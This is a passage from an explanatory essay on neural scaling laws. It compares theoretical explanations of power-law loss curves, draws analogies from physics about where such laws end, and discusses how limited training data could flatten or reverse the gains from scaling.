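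The power law ends when there are no more patterns to learn. In a simulation with 1,000 underlying features, no noise, and a model large enough to represent all of them, loss followed the power law at first, then plunged to zero as the training set approached 1,000 examples. With noisy data, loss kept falling after that point in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training examples. Language models' power laws have exponents below 1, so for them this would be a faster decline. Maloney and colleagues don't know how many underlying features real text or images have, so they can't say where this change would happen. They are also unsure that noise in language behaves as they assumed.

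### Skills learned in order of frequency

A third theory comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023). Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov summarize this line of thought in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). A model has to learn a discrete set of tasks, and if the importance of those tasks follows a power law, so does the loss. One task might be closing a quotation that opened earlier in the sentence, and another recalling the capital of Mongolia. A model that learns the most common tasks first will keep improving, but each new task will help on fewer tokens than the last. The average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each task suddenly.

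Suppose skill k has a frequency proportional to k^−1.5, and lacking any skill adds the same amount of loss each time the model needs it. Once the model has learned the n most frequent skills, its remaining loss is proportional to the sum of k^−1.5 over the skills it hasn't learned. This sum is approximately 2n^−0.5, a power law with an exponent of 0.5. If there are only a million skills, the sum stops there, and the remaining loss is roughly proportional to n^−0.5 − 0.001.

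| Skills learned | Remaining loss, unlimited skills | Remaining loss, one million skills | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1000 | 0.0990 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0316 | 0.0306 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0022 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0 | 100% |

The curve looks like a nearly perfect power law until near its end, where it first bends downward. Someone who expected the law to fail by flattening would see loss fall faster than forecast and might conclude that scaling was working better than ever.

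In practice the downward bend might not be visible either. The table shows only the reducible loss, but researchers have to estimate the irreducible loss from the same data. The curve for a million skills is a power law minus a constant, so the usual formula, a power law plus a constant, would fit it almost exactly. Its only error would be to underestimate the irreducible loss by 0.001. The fit would stay excellent up to the millionth skill, and then loss would stop falling. Maloney and colleagues' formula for a finite number of features also subtracts a constant from a power law, so the same problem arises there.

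The theory also connects the exponents for model size and data, which are otherwise separate. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, then with frequencies of k^−1.5 the number of skills it learns grows as D^(2/3), and loss falls as D^(−1/3). More generally, if each skill takes up the same number of parameters and has frequency k^−(1+α), the exponent is α for model size and α/(1+α) for data. Hoffmann's published exponent of 0.34 for model size would then imply 0.25 for data, fairly close to the published 0.28. The corrected exponent of 0.348 for model size implies 0.26 for data, but the corrected value is 0.366. The simplest version of the theory agrees better with the faulty constants than with the corrected ones. Allowing skills to differ in size or difficulty could perhaps explain the gap, but would also make the theory harder to refute.

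The assumption about frequencies is plausible, since word frequencies follow a power law (Zipf's law), but words aren't skills. A convincing test would need a list of skills and their frequencies that didn't come from the loss curve. Barkeshli and colleagues also criticize the fit that Michaud's group made to six language models because it left out the irreducible loss. Including it nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the fit's squared error by a factor of almost ten.

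### More features than dimensions

The theories so far derive the exponent from the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the exponent comes mostly from the network and is the same for all of today's language models. The argument relies partly on *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers and Ziming Liu.

A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. Features of the text, such as being in French or being part of a recipe, correspond to directions in this m-dimensional space. At most m directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but language models encode far more features than that, so the directions overlap and each feature interferes slightly with the others. This is called superposition. For two random directions, the square of the overlap averages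 1/m. If loss is proportional to this interference, it also falls as 1/m. In this account, the frequencies of the different features affect the height of the loss curve but not its exponent.

Liu and Gore add two more mechanisms. They argue that a model's layers make similar corrections with partly independent errors, which average out, so loss also falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. The last mechanism concerns softmax, the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident of the right token, softmax makes the training signal weaker and weaker, and they find that loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. (Under plain gradient descent, this happens if the gradient shrinks as the square of the reducible loss.)

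A model of width m and depth ℓ has approximately N = 12m²ℓ parameters. When width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 in model size. In a single pass through the data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the exponent for data is also 1/3. If model size and data each grow as the square root of compute, the exponent for compute is 1/6.

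These numbers closely fit the corrected Chinchilla constants, whose exponents are both close to 1/3 and together imply an exponent of 0.178 for compute. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four models from Pythia, a public collection of language models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. But in their main fits, they fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and left out runs with too little training. The Pythia evidence on width and depth comes from only six models. Liu and Gore present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

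Physicists call it universality when systems with different details share the same exponents. Liu and Gore claim universality only for a class of neural networks that includes current language models. The particle-jet models of Uslu and colleagues seem to lie outside this class, since their best model size grew as compute to the power 0.21 instead of 0.5.

The width law might end when a model has as many dimensions as features, although Liu and Gore don't specify a scale at which it would. Each feature could then have its own direction, so the interference would disappear and loss would fall below the power law, as it does when the skills run out in the previous theory. This could be a long way off, because making a model ten times wider with the same proportions takes a thousand times as many parameters. Replacing softmax, or training on data whose next token is much less predictable, could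 change the exponents.

### Power laws from data that have none

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain power laws for the loss to follow one. They connected about 8,000 points with about 50,000 random links and generated sequences by walking from point to point along randomly chosen links. The points have similar numbers of links, and the correlation between steps decays exponentially, so the sequences contain no power law. The researchers then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point.

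The reducible loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted worse, with squared errors about 7 times larger for model size and 24 times larger for data. A table counting how often each point follows each other point would give an exponent of 1 for data, so the transformers improved more slowly with data than the table would.

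This result shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. The surface theory doesn't obviously apply either, because the points have no positions on a smooth surface. Power laws in the data may still help determine the exponent for language. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that power laws could develop in a network's internal activations during training. If so, the argument of Maloney and colleagues might still hold, with the patterns inside the network taking the place of those in the data.

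The same researchers also trained small transformers on simplified versions of English. The simplest version chose each token using only the one before it, and richer versions came from one-layer and two-layer language models. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98 on the simplest text to 0.55 on the one-layer text and 0.50 on the two-layer text. It was also about 0.50 on real text with the same training settings. The exponent for data changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the exponents don't depend on the data at all, although Liu and Gore could reply that their theory describes large, well-trained models, not two-layer ones.

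### Choosing between the theories

A fitted exponent isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. An exponent of 0.34 for model size could mean that text lies on a 12-dimensional surface, that its patterns weaken as i^−1.34, that its skills have frequencies of k^−1.34, or that superposition and averaging across layers give 1/3 and the measurement is slightly off. Each of the first three theories has a quantity that can be adjusted to match almost any exponent. To test them, researchers need to measure that quantity separately, as Sharma and Kaplan did for the surface theory, with disappointing results for language.

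Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest to a test of this kind. They predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. A larger dataset can reveal weaker correlations, which let a model use more distant text to predict the next token. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the loss of models they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

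According to Liu and Gore, these language statistics give an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, about half the 1/3 they find themselves. They suggest that both could be right at different stages of training. The data would determine the exponent early on, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and softmax would determine it later, making the curve steeper. If so, the slope for language models has already changed once, and a line fitted to the early part would have overestimated the later loss.

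Most of these theories also explain the power law in loss by assuming one in the data. Lavie and colleagues call the structure of the data the leading hypothesis, but it doesn't explain why patterns or skills in text should follow a power law, or why the rare patterns that no existing model has learned should follow it too. A forecast that loss will keep falling then depends on a forecast about text that is just as hard to check. Liu and Gore's theory avoids this problem, which makes it attractive for extrapolation, but its exponents still need testing in fits that don't assume them.

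The theories also differ on how the power law would end. Loss would flatten if larger models ran into extra dimensions, and would drop below the curve if they ran out of patterns or skills to learn. Each cutoff depends on a number that nobody can determine from the existing loss curves. The theories make it reasonable to expect smooth scaling over several more orders of magnitude, but none of them predicts how many.

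### How much of the power law comes from the fit?

When Lavie and colleagues suggest that the power-law form may be an artifact of the fits, they cite Barkeshli and colleagues, whose own criticism is narrower. In nearly all of their experiments, a power law plus a constant had at least five times less squared error than an exponential curve, so they have no doubt that something close to a power law is there. (An exponential is a fairly weak rival, however, and they didn't report comparisons with others that stay closer to a power law.)

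They instead challenge the two-term Chinchilla formula. They refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data with a small neural network, which can represent almost any smooth curve, and it predicted held-out runs with about half the formula's squared error. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, most of the exponents for data lay between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the formula requires the same exponent for every size. The exponents also changed with the range of runs included in the fit.

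The training method also matters. Two-layer transformers trained on real text had an exponent for model size of about 0.35 with standard settings and about 0.50 with maximal update parametrization, though the setups also differed in smaller ways. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that small models often fail because training doesn't find a good solution, even though they have enough parameters to represent one. They write that the power law in model size might disappear if researchers could find the best training method for each size.

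## What do power laws in physics tell us about how far a law extends?

Some of the people who developed neural scaling laws came from physics, and their reason for expecting the laws to continue doesn't depend on any one theory of neural networks. Jared Kaplan, first author of OpenAI's 2020 study, spent most of his career as a theoretical physicist and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) said that the trends are as precise as anything in physics or astronomy, and that a pattern seen over many orders of magnitude will probably continue for a long time.

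Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biophysicist, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that loss can sometimes be predicted to several significant figures, a precision he didn't expect to see outside physics, and that nobody had a satisfying explanation for it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, he said he had seen scaling survive enough objections to believe it would probably continue, but conceded that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to support this.

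### The case for expecting a law to continue

Physicists call a relation scale-invariant if it looks the same after zooming in or out. Among smooth curves, only power laws have this property. An exponential decay, y = e^(−x/x₀), lacks it because y falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time x increases by the constant x₀. Someone who measured a short piece of that curve could work out x₀ and estimate where y becomes negligible.

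A pure power law contains no constant that sets a characteristic scale. If the reducible loss falls as a power law in compute, nothing in the curve makes 10^26 FLOP more special than 10^20. Anyone who expects the law to end at a particular scale has to name something else that happens there. A longer record also gives more evidence for the law, because each additional order of magnitude is a range where a hidden constant could have bent the curve but didn't.

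The argument applies only to the reducible loss. Hoffmann's formula also includes a fixed irreducible loss. With the corrected constants, the model-size term equals this irreducible loss at about 9 million parameters, so the total loss has a preferred scale, though developers passed it long ago.

Amodei's guess about the cause of the scaling laws also comes from physics. Some electrical noise contains fluctuations at many frequencies, with power proportional to 1/frequency, and he suspects that the patterns in language are spread just as smoothly from common to rare. A larger network would then always learn a few more of them. (He attributed this noise to heat in a resistor, but thermal noise has nearly equal power at all ordinary frequencies. The 1/frequency kind is flicker noise.) Flicker noise carries the same power in every tenfold range of frequencies, so its total power would be infinite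 if the law had no limits. The law must therefore break down somewhere, but the formula doesn't show where.

### Exponents that follow from units

Some power laws in physics follow from units alone, since a law of nature can't depend on whether people measure in meters or feet. If a relation involves n quantities, and their units combine k independent ones such as length and time, the Buckingham π theorem lets us rewrite it as a relation between n − k pure numbers. If n − k is 1, the single pure number has nothing to depend on, so it must be constant. The original relation is then a power law, and its exponent can be derived from the units without measurement.

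The classic example is turbulence. In a fast-moving fluid, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn until viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, turns their motion into heat. Bernard, in *Turbulence for (and by) amateurs*, explains the theory that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1941. Kolmogorov assumed that well between the largest and smallest eddies, the energy at each size depends on only two things:

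- the wavenumber k, which is larger for smaller eddies and has units of 1/length
- the rate ε at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones, in length²/time³

The energy per unit of wavenumber, E(k), has units of length³/time². That makes three quantities and two independent units, which leaves one pure number. The units cancel in E·k^(5/3)/ε^(2/3), so this combination must be a constant C, and

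E(k) = C·ε^(2/3)·k^(−5/3)

Dimensional analysis can't determine the exponents of neural scaling laws, because the quantities involved have no units. Parameters, tokens and FLOP are counts, and loss is an average of logarithms. Units therefore don't restrict the exponent, or even require the relation to be a power law.

### Why small details can drop out

Physicists have another explanation for power laws that may suit neural networks better. Under high pressure, the difference in density between liquid water and steam shrinks toward zero as the temperature approaches a critical value near 374°C. The difference is proportional to the number of degrees remaining, raised to a power of about 0.33. Some magnets lose their magnetization at a different critical temperature but with the same exponent. The exponent depends on a few general features, such as the number of dimensions, and not on the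 molecules. Physicists say that such systems belong to the same universality class.

Physicists explain this with a procedure called the renormalization group. They average over small blocks of the system, which removes the finest details, then rescale the result to the original size and repeat. Most of the differences between materials shrink with each step, and only a few grow. Near the critical temperature, fluctuations extend much further than the size of a molecule, so the procedure can be repeated many times.

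Even these power laws hold only between the size of a molecule and the size of the largest fluctuations, which grow as the temperature approaches its critical value. Getting ten times closer to that value extends the range only about fourfold, so an experimenter has to control the temperature carefully to see a power law over a wide range of sizes.

Liu and Gore apply the idea of universality to language models, and some of their evidence supports it. Exponents of one-third fit three separately developed families of models, with different coefficients for each. They also cite evidence that a newer training algorithm, Muon, speeds up learning by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. But they don't know which models belong to the universality class. Amodei told Patel that older network designs would have had a different slope.

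The renormalization group is also hard to apply to a language model. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) points out that deep learning has no precise notion of "scale" and no agreed way to average out the details. The paper develops a version for networks that are only weakly nonlinear and whose data already contain power laws. This version removes the patterns too weak to learn from the available data, then rescales the others. These simple networks show a form of universality as the dataset grows, but a transformer trained on text is far from this case.

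### Where the turbulence law ends

Kolmogorov's derivation leaves out the viscosity ν and the size of the whole flow, L. Adding viscosity makes four quantities with two independent units, so there are now two pure numbers. One can write the second as kη, where η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4) is a length, and the law becomes

E(k) = ε^(2/3)·k^(−5/3)·F(kη)

Dimensional analysis doesn't determine the function F. When kη is small, F is nearly constant and the −5/3 law holds. As kη approaches 1, viscosity becomes important and the energy falls much faster with k. The size of the flow limits the law in the same way at small k, so both cutoffs come from quantities that the simple law leaves out.

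Bernard shows that the ratio of the largest to the smallest scales in a turbulent flow, L/η, grows as Re^(3/4). Re is the Reynolds number, which is the typical difference in speed across the flow times the flow's size, divided by the kinematic viscosity. Making the range of scales ten times wider requires a Reynolds number about 22 times higher.

A current of water 100 meters across, with speed differences of about 1 meter per second, has a Reynolds number of about 10^8, so the range covers six orders of magnitude and η is about 0.1 millimeters. If the fluid were 100 times as viscous, roughly like olive oil, the Reynolds number would be 10^6 and η would be about 3 millimeters. Energy would still pass down from the largest eddies at about the same rate, so eddies a few meters across would have the same energy and the same −5/3 slope in both fluids. Measuring those eddies wouldn't show where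 the law ends, and one would have to know the viscosity or measure much smaller eddies to find out.

Gupta, Liu and Bewley (2026), in *Experimental investigation of intermediate-dissipation range energy spectra in shear turbulence*, observed this end of the law in a wind tunnel, using probes 60 micrometers long. The energy followed the −5/3 law over nearly two orders of magnitude in wavenumber. It rose slightly above the law near kη = 0.02 and started to fall away at about 0.08. Someone who stopped measuring at the bump might have concluded that the law underestimated the energy of small eddies. The decline began more than an order of magnitude before kη = 1, the nominal cutoff scale.

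Even between its cutoffs, turbulence may not follow an exact power law. Küchler, Bewley and Bodenschatz (2021), in *Observation of Universality in Decaying Turbulence*, reached very high Reynolds numbers in a wind tunnel filled with a dense gas at up to 15 times atmospheric pressure. They measured how the difference in speed between two points depends on the distance between them. At the highest Reynolds numbers the curves settled into a common shape, as Kolmogorov's theory predicts, but it wasn't the straight line that a power law gives on logarithmic axes. The local exponent, which the theory puts at 2/3, varied by up to 0.2 with distance. Turbulence in the tunnel dies away downstream, but the theory assumes a steady flow, so the result may not apply to ideal turbulence. Still, it shows that many systems can share a curve that isn't a power law.

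### A missing constant

The Rayleigh–Jeans law describes how brightly a warm object radiates at each frequency. In classical physics, this brightness can depend only on the frequency f, the speed of light c, and the temperature expressed as an energy, k_B·T. These four quantities have three independent units, so the units again require a power law, with brightness proportional to k_B·T·f²/c². The law works very well at low frequencies, but it can't hold at every frequency because the total radiation would be infinite.

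Max Planck's formula, which works at every frequency, contains an additional constant of nature, h. This allows a second pure number, hf/(k_B·T), and the classical law fails as that number approaches 1. For an object at 27°C, the results are:

| Frequency | Classical prediction divided by Planck's |
|---|---|
| 6 billion Hz | 1.0005 |
| 60 billion Hz | 1.005 |
| 600 billion Hz | 1.05 |
| 6 trillion Hz | 1.7 |
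| 60 trillion Hz | about 1,500 |

A physicist who had studied only radio waves up to 6 billion Hz would have found the Rayleigh-Jeans law accurate to 0.05%, over as many orders of magnitude as the equipment could cover. At frequencies 10,000 times higher, the law is wrong by a factor of 1,500. Studying the classical theory more closely wouldn't have revealed where it fails, because that depends on Planck's constant, which doesn't appear in the theory. In practice physicists weren't misled, because experimenters had already measured the decline at high frequencies. People who forecast AI have no such measurements of much larger models. They do have an equivalent of the infinite total energy that the classical law predicts, since a pure power law can continue forever only if text has no irreducible loss. In both cases, the problem shows that the law must change but not where.

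### A slight curve

Animal metabolism is a milder case. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber found that the energy an animal uses at rest grows roughly as its body mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Kleiber's law seemed to cover mammals from mice to elephants, a range of more than five orders of magnitude in mass. In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from how blood vessels branch.

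Other biologists kept finding exponents closer to 2/3. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the mammal data curve slightly on logarithmic axes, with a steeper slope for large animals than for small ones. The exponent therefore depends on which animals one includes, which would explain the dispute. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups disagreed about the best model size for much the same reason. The curve also conflicts with the simplest version of the blood-vessel theory, so a plausible derivation did not guarantee that the law was exact.

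### How long is the record?

Power laws in experimental physics often span a much narrower range than Kleiber's. In *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals*, Avnir, Biham and colleagues surveyed 96 reports of fractals, objects whose structure looks similar at every magnification, in the *Physical Review* journals from 1990 to 1996. The reported power laws typically covered about 1.3 orders of magnitude, and most covered between 0.5 and 2. Some ended because the curve bent and others because the measurements ran out, so the survey doesn't show how far the laws extended. The main exceptions Avnir's group names are phase transitions and some models of growth, where a theory with no built-in scale supports the power law.

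By this standard, Kaplan's eight orders of magnitude in compute are impressive. But in most physical examples, both quantities change a lot. The −5/3 law lowers the energy by a factor of about 2,000 over two orders of magnitude in wavenumber, while an exponent of 0.05 lowers the loss by a factor of only 2.5 over eight orders of magnitude in compute. Many curves that aren't power laws could look nearly straight over such a small change in loss.

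Compute may also be the wrong quantity for measuring how far the law has been tested. In Sharma and Kaplan's surface theory, even a model a million times larger may divide its data into only slightly narrower regions. If region width is what matters, the law has been tested over only a narrow range, and its long record in compute is weaker evidence than it seems. By the same reasoning, the next million-fold increase is a smaller extrapolation than it seems.

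### Does the analogy hold?

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in late 2024 that scaling laws "are not physical laws." Nadella called them empirical observations, like Moore's law, and thought some skepticism was healthy. One difference from physical laws is that researchers obtained the exponents by fitting curves rather than deriving them. Another is that developers choose the inputs, and changing the text, network design or training method partway along a trend could change the curve.

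Many physical laws began as fits to data. In 1619 Johannes Kepler announced, from data on six planets, that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Almost 70 years later, Isaac Newton derived this law from his theory of gravity. It also holds for Uranus and Neptune, which astronomers discovered later.

The Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century fit to the planets' distances from the Sun, put them at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n times the Earth's distance. The rule was right to within about 2% for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, but it put Neptune, discovered later, 29% too far out. Its success with the next planet out had not shown that it was a law. Newton's theory explained Kepler's relation by then, but the Titius–Bode rule had no comparable explanation.

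Neural scaling laws are somewhere between these two cases. Cagnetta and colleagues write that before their work, no theory could quantitatively predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on natural language. Their theory predicts them when data is the limit, so scaling laws are no longer entirely empirical fits. But the theory still depends on how far the patterns in text extend.

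Human choice can also help a trend continue. Küchler's group reached higher Reynolds numbers by changing the gas and its pressure, and AI developers can similarly remove whatever is limiting a model's performance. Kaplan said that scaling had often seemed broken over the previous five years, but the cause was a mistake in training, so he mostly uses the laws to check for such mistakes. Like Metz's similar advice, this is sensible engineering, but it makes the law hard to refute. The repaired failures show that some apparent limits could be overcome, but they are much weaker evidence about limits that no change in training could remove.

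### Possible cutoffs for neural networks

Three candidates are the entropy of text, the supply of data and the precision of computers.

The irreducible loss is the entropy of text. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives 1.82 nats per token, or roughly 0.66 bits per character at about four characters per token. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages and estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The fitted value is therefore plausible, although it is near the bottom of Shannon's range and the conversion depends on the text.

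The reducible loss could in principle keep following a power law as the total loss approaches this floor, but researchers would struggle to tell whether it did. For a model like Chinchilla, the reducible loss is about 0.16. With the exponent of 0.178 implied by the corrected constants, cutting that to a tenth would take about 400,000 times as much compute. The remaining 0.016 would be smaller than the random variation between runs, which Kaplan's group put at about 0.02.

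A limited supply of data would be more like the size of a turbulent flow, an external limit on the range over which the law holds. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei compared scaling to a chemical reaction that stops if any of its ingredients (network size, training time or data) runs out.

Numerical precision could matter because computers store each parameter with a limited number of digits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a parameter of 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. If useful updates become smaller as a model improves, rounding could erase more of them and the loss would flatten. Developers often avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the parameters during training. Amodei recalled that numerical problems had made some models appear to level off until researchers found a fix. Engineers can therefore move the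 cutoff set by precision, though this uses more memory and slows computation, but they can't lower the entropy of a given text.

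## What happens when training data run short?

The scaling law for compute assumes that developers can keep adding text as they enlarge their models. If the amount of text D stops growing, the data term B/D^β in Hoffmann's formula stays constant, and enlarging the model can only lower the loss toward E + B/D^β.

Suppose the world has 300 trillion tokens of usable text, which is one recent estimate. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the data term is then 0.0105. At 20 tokens per parameter, the matching model has 15 trillion parameters and a size term of 0.0125, and training it takes 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The table shows the effect of compute beyond that point, with and without more text.

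| Compute | Reducible loss, text fixed | Reducible loss, text grows with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.0230 | 0.0230 |
| 10 times more | 0.0161 | 0.0153 |
| 100 times more | 0.0130 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 times more | 0.0116 | 0.0067 |
| Unlimited | 0.0105 | 0 |

When the amount of text is fixed, the first tenfold increase in compute still removes 30% of the reducible loss, compared with 34% in normal scaling. The next two tenfold increases remove 19% and 11%. The returns fall gradually, so a developer watching only the loss might not notice the shortage during the first tenfold increase.

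Near the best split the two terms are about equal, so even an infinitely large model can only roughly halve the reducible loss. Normal scaling would need about 80 times the compute for the same reduction. An Epoch AI study, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that enlarging models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens is worth about two more orders of magnitude of normal scaling before the gains level off.

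The floor's height is uncertain because it depends on extrapolating β. Hoffmann's published constants give a data term of 0.036, more than three times as high.

### A breakdown predicted in advance

Kaplan and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their laws would eventually contradict each other. Under their rule for dividing compute, training data grow only as compute to the power 0.26. When data are the limit, loss falls as D^−0.095, where D is the amount of training data. Along their recommended path, the data-limited loss therefore falls with an exponent of about 0.025 in compute (the paper rounds this to 0.03), while their compute law predicts a faster fall, with an exponent of 0.050. A model can't do better than its data allow, so the compute law has to fail by the point where the two predictions cross.

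"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so this is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper cautions that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It also conjectures that models at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the text's entropy.

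According to the *New York Times*, as cited in Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026), training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. That is about a thousand times the compute at Kaplan's crossing point.

This doesn't refute the prediction, which assumed that data would grow very slowly. At 10^27 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives under 3 trillion tokens, while the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 58 trillion. If data grow as the square root of compute, the data-limited loss falls with an exponent of about 0.048. This is close to the compute law's exponent, so the contradiction nearly disappears.

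The paper's own analysis of overfitting, where a model memorizes its training text instead of learning general patterns, implied that data should grow as compute to the power 0.54. That exponent is twice the one the paper recommended and close to what Hoffmann's group later measured. In hindsight, the contradiction probably arose because the rule gave models too little data, not because text was running out of information.

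The larger runs also don't show that the compute law held past the crossing. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's loss on the text that Kaplan's group used, and some of those 10^27 operations may have gone into reinforcement learning, which the law doesn't cover. The conjecture about entropy is just as hard to check, because loss per token depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

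### How much text is there?

Epoch AI's estimate of the supply of text starts with Google's index. In the full paper, Villalobos and colleagues put the index at about 250 billion pages, with around 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. With the uncertainty in each number included, their median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They also assumed that training on the remaining text repeatedly could be as useful as having up to five times as much of it. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

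Training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year, and the median forecast was that they would match the size of the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because it is cheaper to run. With five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the forecast date moved to 2027, and with 100 times, to 2025.

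An earlier version of the study, from 2022, estimated the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it up by 2024. The later estimate is about 30 times higher, mostly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers, and that models benefit from training on the same text more than once. Such a large revision in two years suggests that the estimate could change again.

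The newest revision, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), changes little. It estimates that there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public human text and that training sets grow by a factor of 2.7 each year. At that rate, the largest training runs could use all of that text before 2030.

Some developers may already have done so, depending on how many training tokens they use per parameter. A run of 10^27 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio would use about a fifth of the 300 trillion tokens. But Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as that ratio recommends. At 100 times the ratio, the same compute would require 580 trillion tokens, nearly twice the stock.

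The shortage is worse in some languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. A proportional share of the effective stock would be about 4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of what Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. But models can also learn from other languages, so that amount doesn't set a separate limit for Chinese.

Developers could look beyond the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps would bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. That would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using private messages would seriously violate privacy. Epoch AI's 2025 report suggests that images, audio and video might multiply the public stock by ten or more, but nobody knows how much text a minute of video is equivalent to.

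### Reading the same text again

Developers can also make several passes, or epochs, through the same text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law for this, with diminishing returns to each pass. According to a summary by Villalobos and colleagues, developers could make up for losing up to 75% of the text by making four passes through the rest. Further passes helped less and less, and no number of them could help more than having 3 to 15 times as much text.

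In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how well models could perform with a fixed dataset and no limit on compute. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training methods, loss eventually rose as they added epochs, contrary to Muennighoff's formula, in which it can only fall. Larger models didn't solve the problem either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

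The cause was overfitting, and the remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters toward zero during training. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the standard one. With this change, loss fell steadily with size and closely followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. This is the floor from Hoffmann's formula, observed in an experiment. According to the fit, a model with 150 million parameters has a loss of about 3.78, and one with 1.4 billion has 3.47. An infinitely large model would only reach 3.43.

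But the floor depends on the training method as well as the text. Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave better results than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With enough such models and better settings, the estimated floor fell from 3.43 to 3.27. One possible reason is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns, so together they cover more of them.

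The best combination of methods matched the ordinary recipe with 5.17 times less data. An ensemble of eight models takes a lot of compute to run, but the researchers trained one small model to imitate it and kept 83% of the benefit. They expect the saving in data to persist with larger datasets. If it stays at about fivefold, the curve of loss against data would be lower but no steeper. But their main experiments used less than a millionth of the estimated stock of text, so their expectation is a very long extrapolation.

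Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, argue that a shortage can make the curve turn upward instead of flattening. Their formula separates the number of unique tokens, D, from the total number the model reads, T, counting repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is approximately h, and the first two terms of h work like those in Hoffmann's formula. The third term, which represents overfitting, grows with model size and shrinks only with more unique data, not with repetition. For any fixed D there is therefore a best model size, and larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. In a test on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

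Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others, including Muennighoff's, on the runs with the most compute or the most data, which they had left out of the fits. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests.

The two studies seem to disagree about what happens when a model is too large for its data, but they handled weight decay differently. Bryant and Liu fit their formula to one training recipe at a time, including its weight decay. Kim and colleagues retuned the weight decay for every model size, and the upturn in loss disappeared, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters. So a flat curve is probably the best case, and a developer who enlarges a model without adjusting its training could see the loss rise.

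### Text written by models

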